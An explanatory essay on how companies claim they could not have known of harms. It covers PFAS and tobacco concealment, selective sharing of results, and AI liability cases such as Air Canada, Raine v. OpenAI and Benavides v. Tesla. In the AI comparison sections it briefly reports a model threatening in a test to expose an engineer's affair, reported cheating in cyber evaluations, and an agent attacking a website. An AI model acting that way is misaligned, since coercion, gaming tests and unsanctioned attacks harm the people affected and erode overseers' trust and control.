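PFAS are a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans and stain-resistant fabric. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) examined 39 documents from DuPont and 3M, the largest PFAS manufacturers. The documents came from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained them by suing DuPont over pollution.

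In 1961 DuPont's toxicologists found that Teflon-related substances enlarged the livers of rats at low doses. By 1970 the company's laboratory had found one PFAS chemical, C8, to be "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1979 the laboratory reported that two dogs had died after a single dose of a closely related compound. Around 1981 DuPont asked about pregnancies among its exposed workers and learned that two of eight babies had birth defects affecting the eyes. It moved women away from C8 but told employees that it knew of no evidence that the chemical had caused birth defects at the company. Eight births are too few to establish a cause, but DuPont had enough reason for concern to move the women, and it withheld that reason from them.

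DuPont's doctor found raised liver enzymes nearly four times as often in workers near the Teflon process as in a comparison group. The company sent the samples to two laboratories, which got broadly similar measurements but defined "normal" differently. DuPont adopted the more permissive definition and decided there was no conclusive evidence of a problem.

Gaber and colleagues say that the companies knew about the toxicity forty years before the public health community. That figure seems to compare the 1970 report on toxicity with the confirmation of human diseases in 2011. University and government researchers were publishing evidence of liver damage in animals from the 1980s, so comparing similar kinds of evidence would give a shorter gap. Gaber and colleagues' own timeline still shows at least 21 years between the companies' findings of harm and the public ones.

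Unlike the tobacco companies, DuPont and 3M engaged in what Gaber and colleagues call "the production of silence" more than the manufacture of doubt. They mostly withheld unfavourable results, and the archive contained no evidence of a campaign to send favourable studies to policymakers. Silence was enough because few outsiders were studying the chemicals. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a 2026 medical review, adds that the companies did remarkably little in-depth research in response to their early findings.

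### How true results can mislead

A company can mislead people without hiding or falsifying anything. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) built a mathematical model of one way to do this, which they call selective sharing.

In the model, scientists are comparing two options, such as two medical treatments. Everyone knows that option A succeeds 50% of the time. Option B actually succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but nobody knows whether it is slightly better than A or slightly worse. In each round, the scientists who favour B test it several times and tell their colleagues the results. Everyone updates their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policymakers start out sceptical of B, run no tests, and listen to some of the scientists.

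The model then adds a propagandist who wants policymakers to prefer A. The propagandist sees all the scientists' results but shares only those in which B succeeded less than half the time. These results are real, and the scientists who produced them did nothing wrong.

Small studies produce many such results. A study that tests B ten times will show fewer than five successes about 26% of the time by chance, while a study that tests it 100 times will show fewer than 50 only about 13% of the time. Splitting the same number of trials into smaller studies also produces more results, as the table shows for 1,000 trials.

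| Trials per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study makes B look worse | Misleading studies to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 26% | 26 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.07% | 0.0007 |

Suppose that a policymaker sees only the 26 misleading studies from the first row. On average they contain about 91 successes in 260 trials, a success rate of 35%. To see how much this matters, compare two hypotheses, that B succeeds 55% of the time and that it succeeds 45% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount. With *s* successes and *f* failures, the odds change by a factor of

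(0.55/0.45)^(*s* − *f*)

For the 26 studies, *s* − *f* is −78, which shifts the odds against B by about six million to one. All 100 studies together contain about 550 successes and 450 failures, so *s* − *f* is +100, which shifts the odds in B's favour by about 500 million to one. The policymaker has reasoned correctly from true results but is nearly certain of the wrong answer.

Policymakers in the model also hear from scientists directly, so the scientists' influence competes with the propagandist's. Suppose that 20 scientists each run a ten-trial study of B. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a balance of +1. The propagandist finds about 5.2 misleading studies per round, with an average balance of −3 each, or about −16 in total. A policymaker who listens to ten of the scientists gets +10 from them and −16 from the propagandist, and drifts towards the wrong belief, while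 one who listens to all 20 gets +20 from them and drifts slowly towards the truth. If the scientists ran 100-trial studies instead, an average study would have a balance of +10, and listening to just two scientists would outweigh the propagandist.

Weatherall and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where policymakers could become nearly certain that A was better while the scientists all came to agree on B. Adding scientists often made matters worse if policymakers still listened to the same number of them, because the propagandist had more results to choose from. A propagandist who could fund research did best by splitting it into the smallest possible studies and publishing only the failures. Journalists could do some of the same damage by accident. When a journalist in the model reported one result for each side in every round, policymakers still moved towards the truth,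 but much more slowly than if they had seen all the evidence.

Selective sharing can also be a form of distraction. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, a respected researcher who showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. Hueper was right, and his work helped cigarette companies by giving them another cause of the disease to talk about.

The model shows that selective sharing can work, but not how much of the long delay in regulating tobacco was due to it. The model's policymakers are also rather naive, since they never ask why they are seeing a particular result. A suspicious reader would ask how many other studies there were, which is hard to find out when only the company knows.

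### A list of tactics

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) identified 28 tactics by comparing five cases: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and a group of scientists around the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down climate change. All five groups attacked the design of unfavourable studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated or absolute language, and sought influence over government. Four of the five suppressed incriminating information.

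Goldberg and Vandenberg suggest that the five shared tactics are the strongest indication that doubt is manufactured. Their evidence doesn't support this, because they did not examine any companies whose doubts were honest. A falsely accused company will also criticise the studies against it, hire experts and lobby officials. A tactic helps tell the two apart only if it is more common among guilty companies than among innocent ones. Suppressing results might therefore be a better indication than criticising a study's design, even though fewer of the five groups did it. Goldberg and Vandenberg acknowledge that they chose well-documented cases and sometimes had to infer intent.

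### When the companies were largely right

Bendectin was a pill for nausea in pregnancy that the US drug company Merrell introduced in 1956. Parents of children with birth defects later brought more than a thousand lawsuits blaming the drug. Merrell denied the claims but stopped selling Bendectin in 1983 because of the cost of the litigation. One case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, reached the US Supreme Court in 1993. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that Bendectin caused malformations. The families' experts relied on animal studies, chemical similarities to other substances and unpublished reanalyses of the human data. The Supreme Court told judges to assess whether expert evidence was scientifically reliable, and in 1995 an appeals court excluded the families' evidence. In 2013 the US Food and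 Drug Administration approved a new pill with the same two active ingredients.

Anyone who judged the Bendectin dispute by reputation would probably have got it wrong. Merrell had falsified animal data about an earlier drug, MER/29, and had distributed thalidomide, which does cause severe birth defects, to American doctors for trials. It had a financial interest in denying that Bendectin was dangerous, and it used the same kinds of argument as a tobacco company. On the other side, William McBride, an Australian doctor who had helped expose thalidomide and who testified against Bendectin, lost his medical licence in 1993 for publishing false results about another drug.

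The case of silicone breast implants is less clear-cut. In 1992 the FDA restricted implants filled with silicone gel because manufacturers had not shown they were safe. Many women sued, alleging that silicone had caused systemic diseases such as lupus. One manufacturer, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, later reviewed the research. Its report, *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999), found no convincing evidence that the implants caused such diseases.

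The committee did find that ruptures, infections and painful hardening of the surrounding tissue were common. Companies had sold implants since the 1960s, but the first large studies of systemic disease appeared only in the 1990s. The manufacturers were largely right about systemic disease, but for decades they had little evidence for their position. If implants had caused it, the companies would have found out only after customers became ill. In 2011 the FDA reported a possible link between implants and a rare cancer of the immune system, whereas most of the lawsuits had been about other dangers.

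Neither set of manufacturers could have proved its product completely safe. As with the pharmacy's clean tests, a study that finds no harm can only show that the risk is below some level. A critic can always say that a larger study might find harm, which is the tobacco companies' argument in reverse.

### The case against looking for manufactured doubt

The philosophers Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that trying to identify and discredit illegitimate dissent is a mistake. They accept that industries have deliberately misled the public, but object that nobody has a reliable test for recognising illegitimate dissent. The possible tests they consider are bad faith, failure to follow scientific standards, and willingness to impose risks unfairly on others. Motives are hard to establish, somebody with bad motives can still be right, and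 scientists often disagree about standards. Some researchers will also keep valid criticisms to themselves if they expect their dissent to arouse suspicion.

De Melo-Martín and Intemann also think that the search for doubt-mongers misrepresents how policy works, because it implies that dissent is what keeps governments from acting. People who agree about the science may still disagree about which risks are worth taking, and a government can restrict a chemical without waiting for everyone to agree.

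This criticism is strong against anyone who infers dishonesty from a list of tactics, and the Bendectin case supports it. It has less force against the verdict on the tobacco companies. The trial lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits, many of them the companies' own records, so Kessler could judge motives from those records instead of guessing from public behaviour. The companies could also challenge the evidence, and they won on some points. Dated internal records are therefore much more informative than tone for judging a new claim.

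### Hindsight and missing files

Even good records can mislead people who know the outcome. In an experiment described in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for precautions against a future flood. Three quarters thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. A second group received the same information but also learned that a flood had happened, and most of them thought the city had been negligent.

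This hindsight bias affects each of the historical cases. DuPont's 1961 finding about rats' livers looks like an obvious warning now, but companies also receive many warnings that prove unfounded. An investigator who reads only the warnings that came true will overestimate how obvious the danger was. Investigators can guard against this by asking what other well-informed people believed at the time. Supran and colleagues did this by comparing Exxon's projections with those of independent scientists, and Kessler did it by recording that there was no consensus before 1964.

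A second problem is selection, because these cases are famous only because the documents surfaced. The UCSF Industry Documents Library holds 14 million documents from tobacco companies, whereas Gaber and colleagues had 39 on PFAS. A company that successfully hid a danger, or destroyed its files, does not appear in the literature. Neither does one that honestly said "we don't know", investigated and found nothing, because nobody sues over that or writes its history. The famous cases therefore show that some corporate claims of uncertainty were dishonest, but they can't be used to estimate how often such claims are.

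People also select evidence within a single case. In an archive of 14 million documents, a determined reader can probably find an employee who said almost anything. Like the propagandist in the model, a lawyer or historian who quotes only the worst memos shares real evidence that favours one side. The PFAS documents came from the lawyer who sued DuPont. That is no reason to doubt their authenticity, but they may not represent the rest of the files.

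### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nelson's comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels is strongest on control over information. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also draw lessons from consumer products and energy, and they find "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry. Outsiders usually lack access to a developer's training records and unpublished tests. Similarly, until at least 1990, PFAS researchers could not buy the radioactively labelled C8 they needed to trace how the chemical moves through the body, which may have held back independent research.

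Selective sharing is also easy with AI. A developer can test several versions of a model on many small sets of questions, with different wordings and settings. Some results will look good by chance. If the developer publishes only those, they will give a false impression even though every number is accurate. Critics can do the same thing by circulating a few terrible answers without saying how many they collected. In both cases, readers need to know the total number of tests.

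The comparison between tobacco and AI companies is weakest on what they say about danger. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes were harmful, and none advertised that its laboratory mice had developed tumours. In the 1950s they also agreed not to advertise their own brands as less risky than the others. AI leaders, by contrast, warn publicly about their own technology. Developers compete over safety, and some publish embarrassing results, as Anthropic did when its model threatened in a test to expose an engineer's affair.

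However, a company can be open about the dangers of AI in general and still be vague about a particular product. Its chief executive can warn that AI may one day threaten humanity without revealing how often its current chatbot gives bad advice about medicines. General warnings can even help a company avoid blame. If everybody has heard that chatbots make mistakes, the company can say that the customer should have known, much as the tobacco companies eventually said of smokers.

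Tobacco companies also raised a different kind of doubt, about whether their product caused harm at all. With AI, the harm is often plain from the conversation itself, and the dispute is over whether the company could have predicted or prevented it. AI developers have a better case on that question than the tobacco companies had on theirs, because some of the limits on developers' knowledge are real. Cigarettes also changed slowly enough for scientists to study them for decades, while developers replace AI models within months. By the time outsiders have established how a model behaves, its developer may have withdrawn it.

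The public has seen far fewer internal documents from AI companies than from tobacco companies, so it is too early to say which older industry AI companies resemble most. On the public evidence, PFAS makers may be a closer parallel than tobacco companies. DuPont and 3M did not need a large campaign to create doubt, because outsiders knew too little to challenge them. An AI developer could benefit in the same way by not testing for a particular harm, or by not publishing the results, without misleading anyone about the science.

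## How do claims of unforeseeable behaviour fare in court?

Lawsuits can force a company to open its files, as they did with the tobacco companies, and can end with a judge or jury deciding whether "we could not have known" was true. Few reach that decision, because companies settle, or win or lose on other grounds. Even when a court does rule on knowledge, it considers only what that company knew, or should have known, for the purposes of one particular claim, so a defence that defeats one claim may not defeat another.

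### Where knowledge matters in a lawsuit

Suppose a customer follows the pharmacy chatbot's advice, takes two medicines together and ends up in hospital. If the customer sues for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care, the claim can succeed only if the harm was foreseeable. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the pharmacy's position would have anticipated that kind of harm, whether or not anyone at the pharmacy actually did.

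The customer could also claim that the company behind the chatbot failed to warn of the danger. California law requires a manufacturer to warn of risks that it knew about, or that the best scientific knowledge available at the time could have revealed. This can be more demanding than negligence, because a developer that tested as carefully as its competitors may still have missed a discoverable risk.

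Punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, usually require proof of a worse state of mind than compensation does. In California the plaintiff has to show malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. If a company ignored a danger, the plaintiff generally has to show that a senior person knew of it and consciously disregarded it. Ignorance therefore helps a company most against punitive damages. A developer that never tested its chatbot on medicines may have to pay the victim's hospital bill but avoid a much larger punitive award, because no executive ever saw a bad result.

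The outcome often depends on how precisely the court describes the harm. The pharmacy could not have foreseen this particular answer, but it could have foreseen that some customers would get dangerous advice. Florida's Supreme Court addressed this problem in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), after a man's trenching machine hit an underground cable and injured him. The judges asked only whether the power company's activity created a general "zone of risk" when deciding whether it owed anyone a duty of care. They considered the details of the accident later, when deciding whether the company's carelessness had caused the injury.

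The best-known ruling on what a manufacturer should have known is *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). Clarence Borel had installed asbestos insulation since 1936 and developed two fatal lung diseases. The manufacturers argued that the danger to insulation workers, as opposed to people in asbestos factories, had become clear only in the 1960s. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict against them. It ruled that a manufacturer is "held to the knowledge and skill of an expert", so it must keep up with research and is presumed to know the findings. It must also test its product, and test more when the danger is greater. There was evidence that none of the manufacturers had ever tested their insulation's effect on the people who installed it.

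Borel's lawyers needed to show only constructive knowledge, so they did not have to prove what the executives actually knew. They could rely on published medical research and the absence of tests. The most damaging letters between asbestos executives surfaced only in 1977, four years after the ruling. Tobacco plaintiffs alleging fraud needed documents of that kind.

Applied to AI, the *Borel* rule would give a developer little excuse for failing to look for problems. An expert in language models knows that they invent facts and tend to agree with their users, so a developer could hardly plead ignorance of either. The rule is less helpful for failures that no expert had yet discovered, and harder to apply where the research changes every month. It is also a rule about manufacturers, so the pharmacy could reasonably reply that it only bought its chatbot and can't be expected to know what an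 AI laboratory knows.

### Do opaque models defeat the legal tests?

Some lawyers doubt that these tests can work for AI. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) explains that courts find out what people intended or foresaw by cross-examining witnesses, reading emails and relying on assumptions about how people usually behave. Nobody can cross-examine a neural network. If its creators can't tell how it reaches its decisions, they may not be able to foresee those decisions, and a court can then infer little about the creators' intentions from what the system did.

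The law may require proof that a trader meant to move the price before it treats a trade as market manipulation. If a bank told a trading program only to make money, the program could discover that manipulating prices is profitable and do so, though perhaps nobody at the bank intended it. A similar problem arises when a court has to examine the reasons for a decision, for example to establish whether an official discriminated on purpose, and the decision came from a system that cannot give reliable reasons.

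Bathaee is persuasive about laws of this kind, but less so about negligence. Bathaee reasons that if creators can't explain a decision, they may not be able to foresee it, but a company can measure how often its chatbot fails without being able to explain why. The conduct at issue in a negligence case is also the company's, so the court can hear from its engineers and read their emails, test results and the minutes of the meeting where someone approved the release.

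Courts "need not always pierce the black box to assign liability", the law professor Anat Lior says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without an explanation of how the system works. Ryan Calo, another law professor, expects courts to require proof of negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, but the norms for these are still taking shape. A plaintiff who can't say what a careful developer would have done will struggle, even if the model is well understood.

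Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. When a system only assists a human decision, courts would apply the existing tests largely unchanged. When it acts by itself, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what constraints its creators or users imposed and how vigilantly they monitored it. Most of these are facts about people, which courts already know how to investigate, so the proposal departs less from negligence law than the diagnosis suggests.

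### "The AI did it"

The boldest way to use a model's unpredictability as a defence is to blame the model. The usual example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims case from British Columbia. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

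The best-known case of a company blaming its AI rests partly on a tribunal member's paraphrase of a weak argument. The member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that Air Canada had "in effect" suggested that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The airline had denied responsibility for what the chatbot said without explaining why, and it gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Many retellings, including one that the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reproduces, attribute the "separate legal entity" claim to Air Canada itself.

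Rivers didn't need to know how the chatbot worked to find that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its information accurate. He also found that it "makes no difference" whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, but they could easily adopt its reasoning. The reasoning works best when the company knows the right answer, as an airline knows its own refund policy. It would be harder to apply to an agent that did something its maker had no policy about.

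California has since ruled out the defence. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The wording covers the whole supply chain, so it would apply to both the pharmacy and the developer.

If a company carelessly leaves a gate open and a stranger walks in and commits a crime, the company can argue that the stranger's independent act broke the chain of causation between its carelessness and the harm. A developer might try to make the same argument about its model's actions, but AB 316 prevents this in California.

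The law's effect is debatable, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no example of a defendant succeeding with the defence it bans. Supporters wanted to avoid decades of litigation over the defence. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the ban as excluding any evidence about the AI, even evidence about causation or whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. The committee replied that defendants could still present such evidence, and the enacted text says so explicitly. Defendants may also present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

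A company can therefore restate "the agent attacked the website by itself" as "no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to attack a website". The facts are the same, but a plaintiff can answer the second version with evidence. After AISI's incident in July 2026, a lawyer could have pointed to the institute's own earlier report of cheating in its cyber evaluations. No comparable test exists for whether a machine acted "autonomously", which is a good reason to keep that question out of court.

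### "Nobody could have foreseen this"

Most current disputes concern foreseeability. An early ruling came in a case about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed.

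The defendants argued that they owed Sewell no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Garcia replied first that they controlled the app, but the judge found no authority for treating control of an app like a hospital's custody of a patient. The judge accepted Garcia's second argument, based on *McCain*, and wrote that by releasing the app to the public, the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that they were in a position to control.

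The judge had to assume at this stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so that sentence is not a finding. Garcia alleged, for example, that Google had refused in 2021 to release an earlier chatbot by the same engineers, citing its safety policies, and that its employees had warned of users reading too much into a chatbot's words. These allegations never went to trial, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle. The law professor Eric Goldman, who was sceptical of the ruling from the start, suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope.

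#### What OpenAI could have known about Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In their amended complaint, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI*, they argue against a claim the company had not yet made, that it could not have foreseen the death. They call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and deny that it was an "unforeseen edge case". They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to continue them, and that it loosened its rules again two months before Adam died. They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

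In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. Defendants in product cases often plead every kind of misuse together, so "unforeseeable" may be more a lawyer's precaution than a considered statement about what the company knew.

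The claim is still weak. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and companies don't usually prohibit uses they haven't anticipated. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). That may help show that the company took care, but it also suggests that OpenAI expected suicidal users and prepared for them.

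OpenAI's stronger argument is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said the full chat history shows this, that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and that people he turned to had ignored him. A jury could find that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger and still accept this argument. Both sides are quoting from the same chat history, and either a few terrible exchanges or a hundred referrals to a helpline can mislead when read without the rest.

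In October 2025, six months after Adam's death, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that came to about 1.2 million people a week. A company with those numbers could not call a suicidal user unforeseeable.

The figures don't measure how often ChatGPT responds badly to these people, but OpenAI also published some evidence on that. In deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updated model behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Adam's conversations were very long, and OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, something it said it had "learned over time".

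All of this became public after Adam died, so it doesn't establish what OpenAI knew while he was alive. But the figures show the kind of thing a developer can learn by using software to count conversations and by grading answers against a standard. Under the *Borel* rule, a court would ask whether an expert developer should have done the same a year earlier. It would matter even more when OpenAI's staff first saw such numbers, which only the company's internal records can establish.

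#### Knowing the model and knowing the user

In the case about the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it lacked a different kind of knowledge. The attack killed two men in April 2025, and Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Her lawsuit alleges that the suspected gunman had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, according to PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. It also alleges that OpenAI "should have realized" where his messages, taken together, were leading, as Legal Reader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) reports.

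OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could find in public sources. It has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anybody, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has opposed the motion, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes her response to OpenAI's First Amendment argument.

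The uncertainty here is about a person. ChatGPT may have behaved exactly as its developers expected, since thousands of students might ask when a building is busy. Nobody could infer a plan for murder from that question alone. OpenAI's claim that it did not know the gunman's intentions could therefore be true even if it had understood its model perfectly.

Rare intentions are hard to detect because even accurate software can flag far more harmless users than dangerous ones. If ten of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were planning a mass shooting, software that correctly flagged 90% of dangerous users and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would flag nine of the ten, along with about 800,000 other people. The accuracy figures and the number of people planning shootings are invented for this example.

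| | Suicidal planning | Planning a mass shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Users per week | 1.2 million | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 1.08 million | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 800,000 | about 800,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 57% | about 0.001% |

The same software would be right more than half the time about suicide and wrong nearly every time about shootings. Its mistakes about shootings would also do more harm. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but sending the police to 800,000 innocent people would be intolerable.

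The calculation favours OpenAI only if the gunman's messages were as ordinary as the company suggests. Joshi's case rests on the combination of messages, and someone who asks about crowds, weapons and past shootings stands out far more than someone who asks only about crowds. How much this gunman stood out depends on what is in the chat log and has little to do with the science of language models.

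A company also loses this excuse once somebody tells it about a particular user. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended the man's account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. The woman's lawyer said OpenAI had refused to act for months. The judge kept the account blocked and ordered the company to hand over the man's chat logs by 17 April, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. The two sides disagree about when OpenAI knew, and dated letters or emails can settle that.

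#### When it helps to have known

OpenAI did better in *Walters v. OpenAI* by admitting that its model made mistakes. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia. OpenAI argued that the journalist knew the statement was false and that its terms of use warned users that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable". The judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Ballard Spahr, 2024), but ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025.

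She reasoned that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and other signs that something was wrong. She also found that Walters had suffered no damage, because the journalist checked the story and never published it, and that he had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently. His lawyers argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to make things up, but she thought that this would amount to liability without fault. Because Walters was a public figure, he also needed evidence that OpenAI knew this particular statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility, and knowing that ChatGPT makes errors in general was not enough.

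In *Garcia*, a general awareness of danger helped the plaintiff because it supported a duty to take care. In *Walters*, it helped the defendant because OpenAI had warned its users of the danger. OpenAI can therefore tell one court that ChatGPT's errors are well known and another that a particular use of it was unforeseeable. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, but a judge who hears that a use was unforeseeable ought to ask about the errors OpenAI says are well known.

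*Walters* is also an unusually easy case for the defence, because the user was a professional journalist who had the original lawsuit at hand and distrusted the answer. The pharmacy's customer has no such document to check, and an on-screen warning that chatbots make mistakes wouldn't help them work out which medicines to worry about.

#### What the chatbot cases have decided so far

The litigation has grown quickly, but the rulings so far mostly concern whether and where cases can proceed. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause or dismiss a lawsuit in which the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. OpenAI had argued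 that a state case already covered the same issues, according to Courthouse News. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI could have foreseen the killing.

Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarise the states' main allegation as unfounded claims of safety. A family suing for negligence has to answer the objection that nobody could have predicted what the chatbot would do to one teenager, whereas a state alleging deception can compare what OpenAI told parents with the evidence it had at the time. A company that couldn't know how its product would behave also had no basis for promising that the product was safe.

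The states also allege that whistleblowers had pointed out the dangers and that OpenAI released models without enough testing. These allegations are also unproven. The National Law Review commentary *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the defence "we couldn't have known" will fail once plaintiffs obtain the companies' internal documents. This is a guess, since the public hasn't seen those documents, and they could equally show that a company looked hard for dangers and missed something.

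### "The record does not exist"

A company can also say that nobody can establish what its system did because the data is missing, as happened in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to a verdict. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

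The car had recorded the moments before the crash and sent the data to Tesla within minutes. When the victims' side asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have it. Years later, The Washington Post reported in August 2025, a hacker working for the victims' side recovered the data from the car's own computer, along with signs that Tesla had received a copy. Tesla then found the copy on its servers. The company denied hiding anything, and its lawyer told the jury that Tesla had mistakenly thought the data was gone.

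Tesla's explanation may be true, since large companies do lose track of files. But it is a poor excuse, because Tesla had the record throughout and could have found it by searching properly. Its statement was false whatever the motive. Finding a file disproves the claim that it doesn't exist, though in this case that took several years and the work of a hacker. Most claims that something about an AI system was unknowable are harder to refute, because they depend on what a test would have shown.

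In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Insurance Journal, the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation, which was Tesla's share of the loss, and $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors don't publish their reasons, so we can't tell whether the punitive damages were punishment for the missing data. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* mentions suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data, as well as the emphasis on earlier crashes and on the company's habit of overstating what Autopilot could do.

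The victims argued mainly that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was built for and done more to keep drivers attentive. Tesla replied that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Like OpenAI in the shooting case, Tesla could not have known what one customer would do, but distraction was much easier to plan for than a mass shooting. Drivers look away from the road every day, and in 2017 federal crash investigators had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

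In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal is pending in the Eleventh Circuit. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief urging the court to throw the verdict out. The Chamber argues that the punitive damages are excessive and that product liability law should not require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.

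The argument about standard features also matters to AI developers. If common practice sets the limit of a company's duty, no developer can be blamed for missing a danger that none of them tests for. American courts have long been wary of that conclusion. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the owners of two tugboats caught in a storm argued that few tugs carried radios to receive weather reports. The judges held them responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

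## What happens when a developer tells an auditor that a system cannot be explained?

An auditor can examine an AI system before it has harmed anyone, which a court rarely does. But a court can order a company to hand over its files, while an auditor usually sees only what the company agrees to show. When a company says its system cannot be explained, it may mean that nobody could explain it, or only that nobody could do so with the access the auditor has.

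### Somebody decided that it was good enough

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because organisations build or buy systems for a purpose. Before a bank uses a program to score borrowers, somebody has to decide that it is good enough for the job. That person has reasons, or ought to, and an auditor can ask for them without understanding how the program works.

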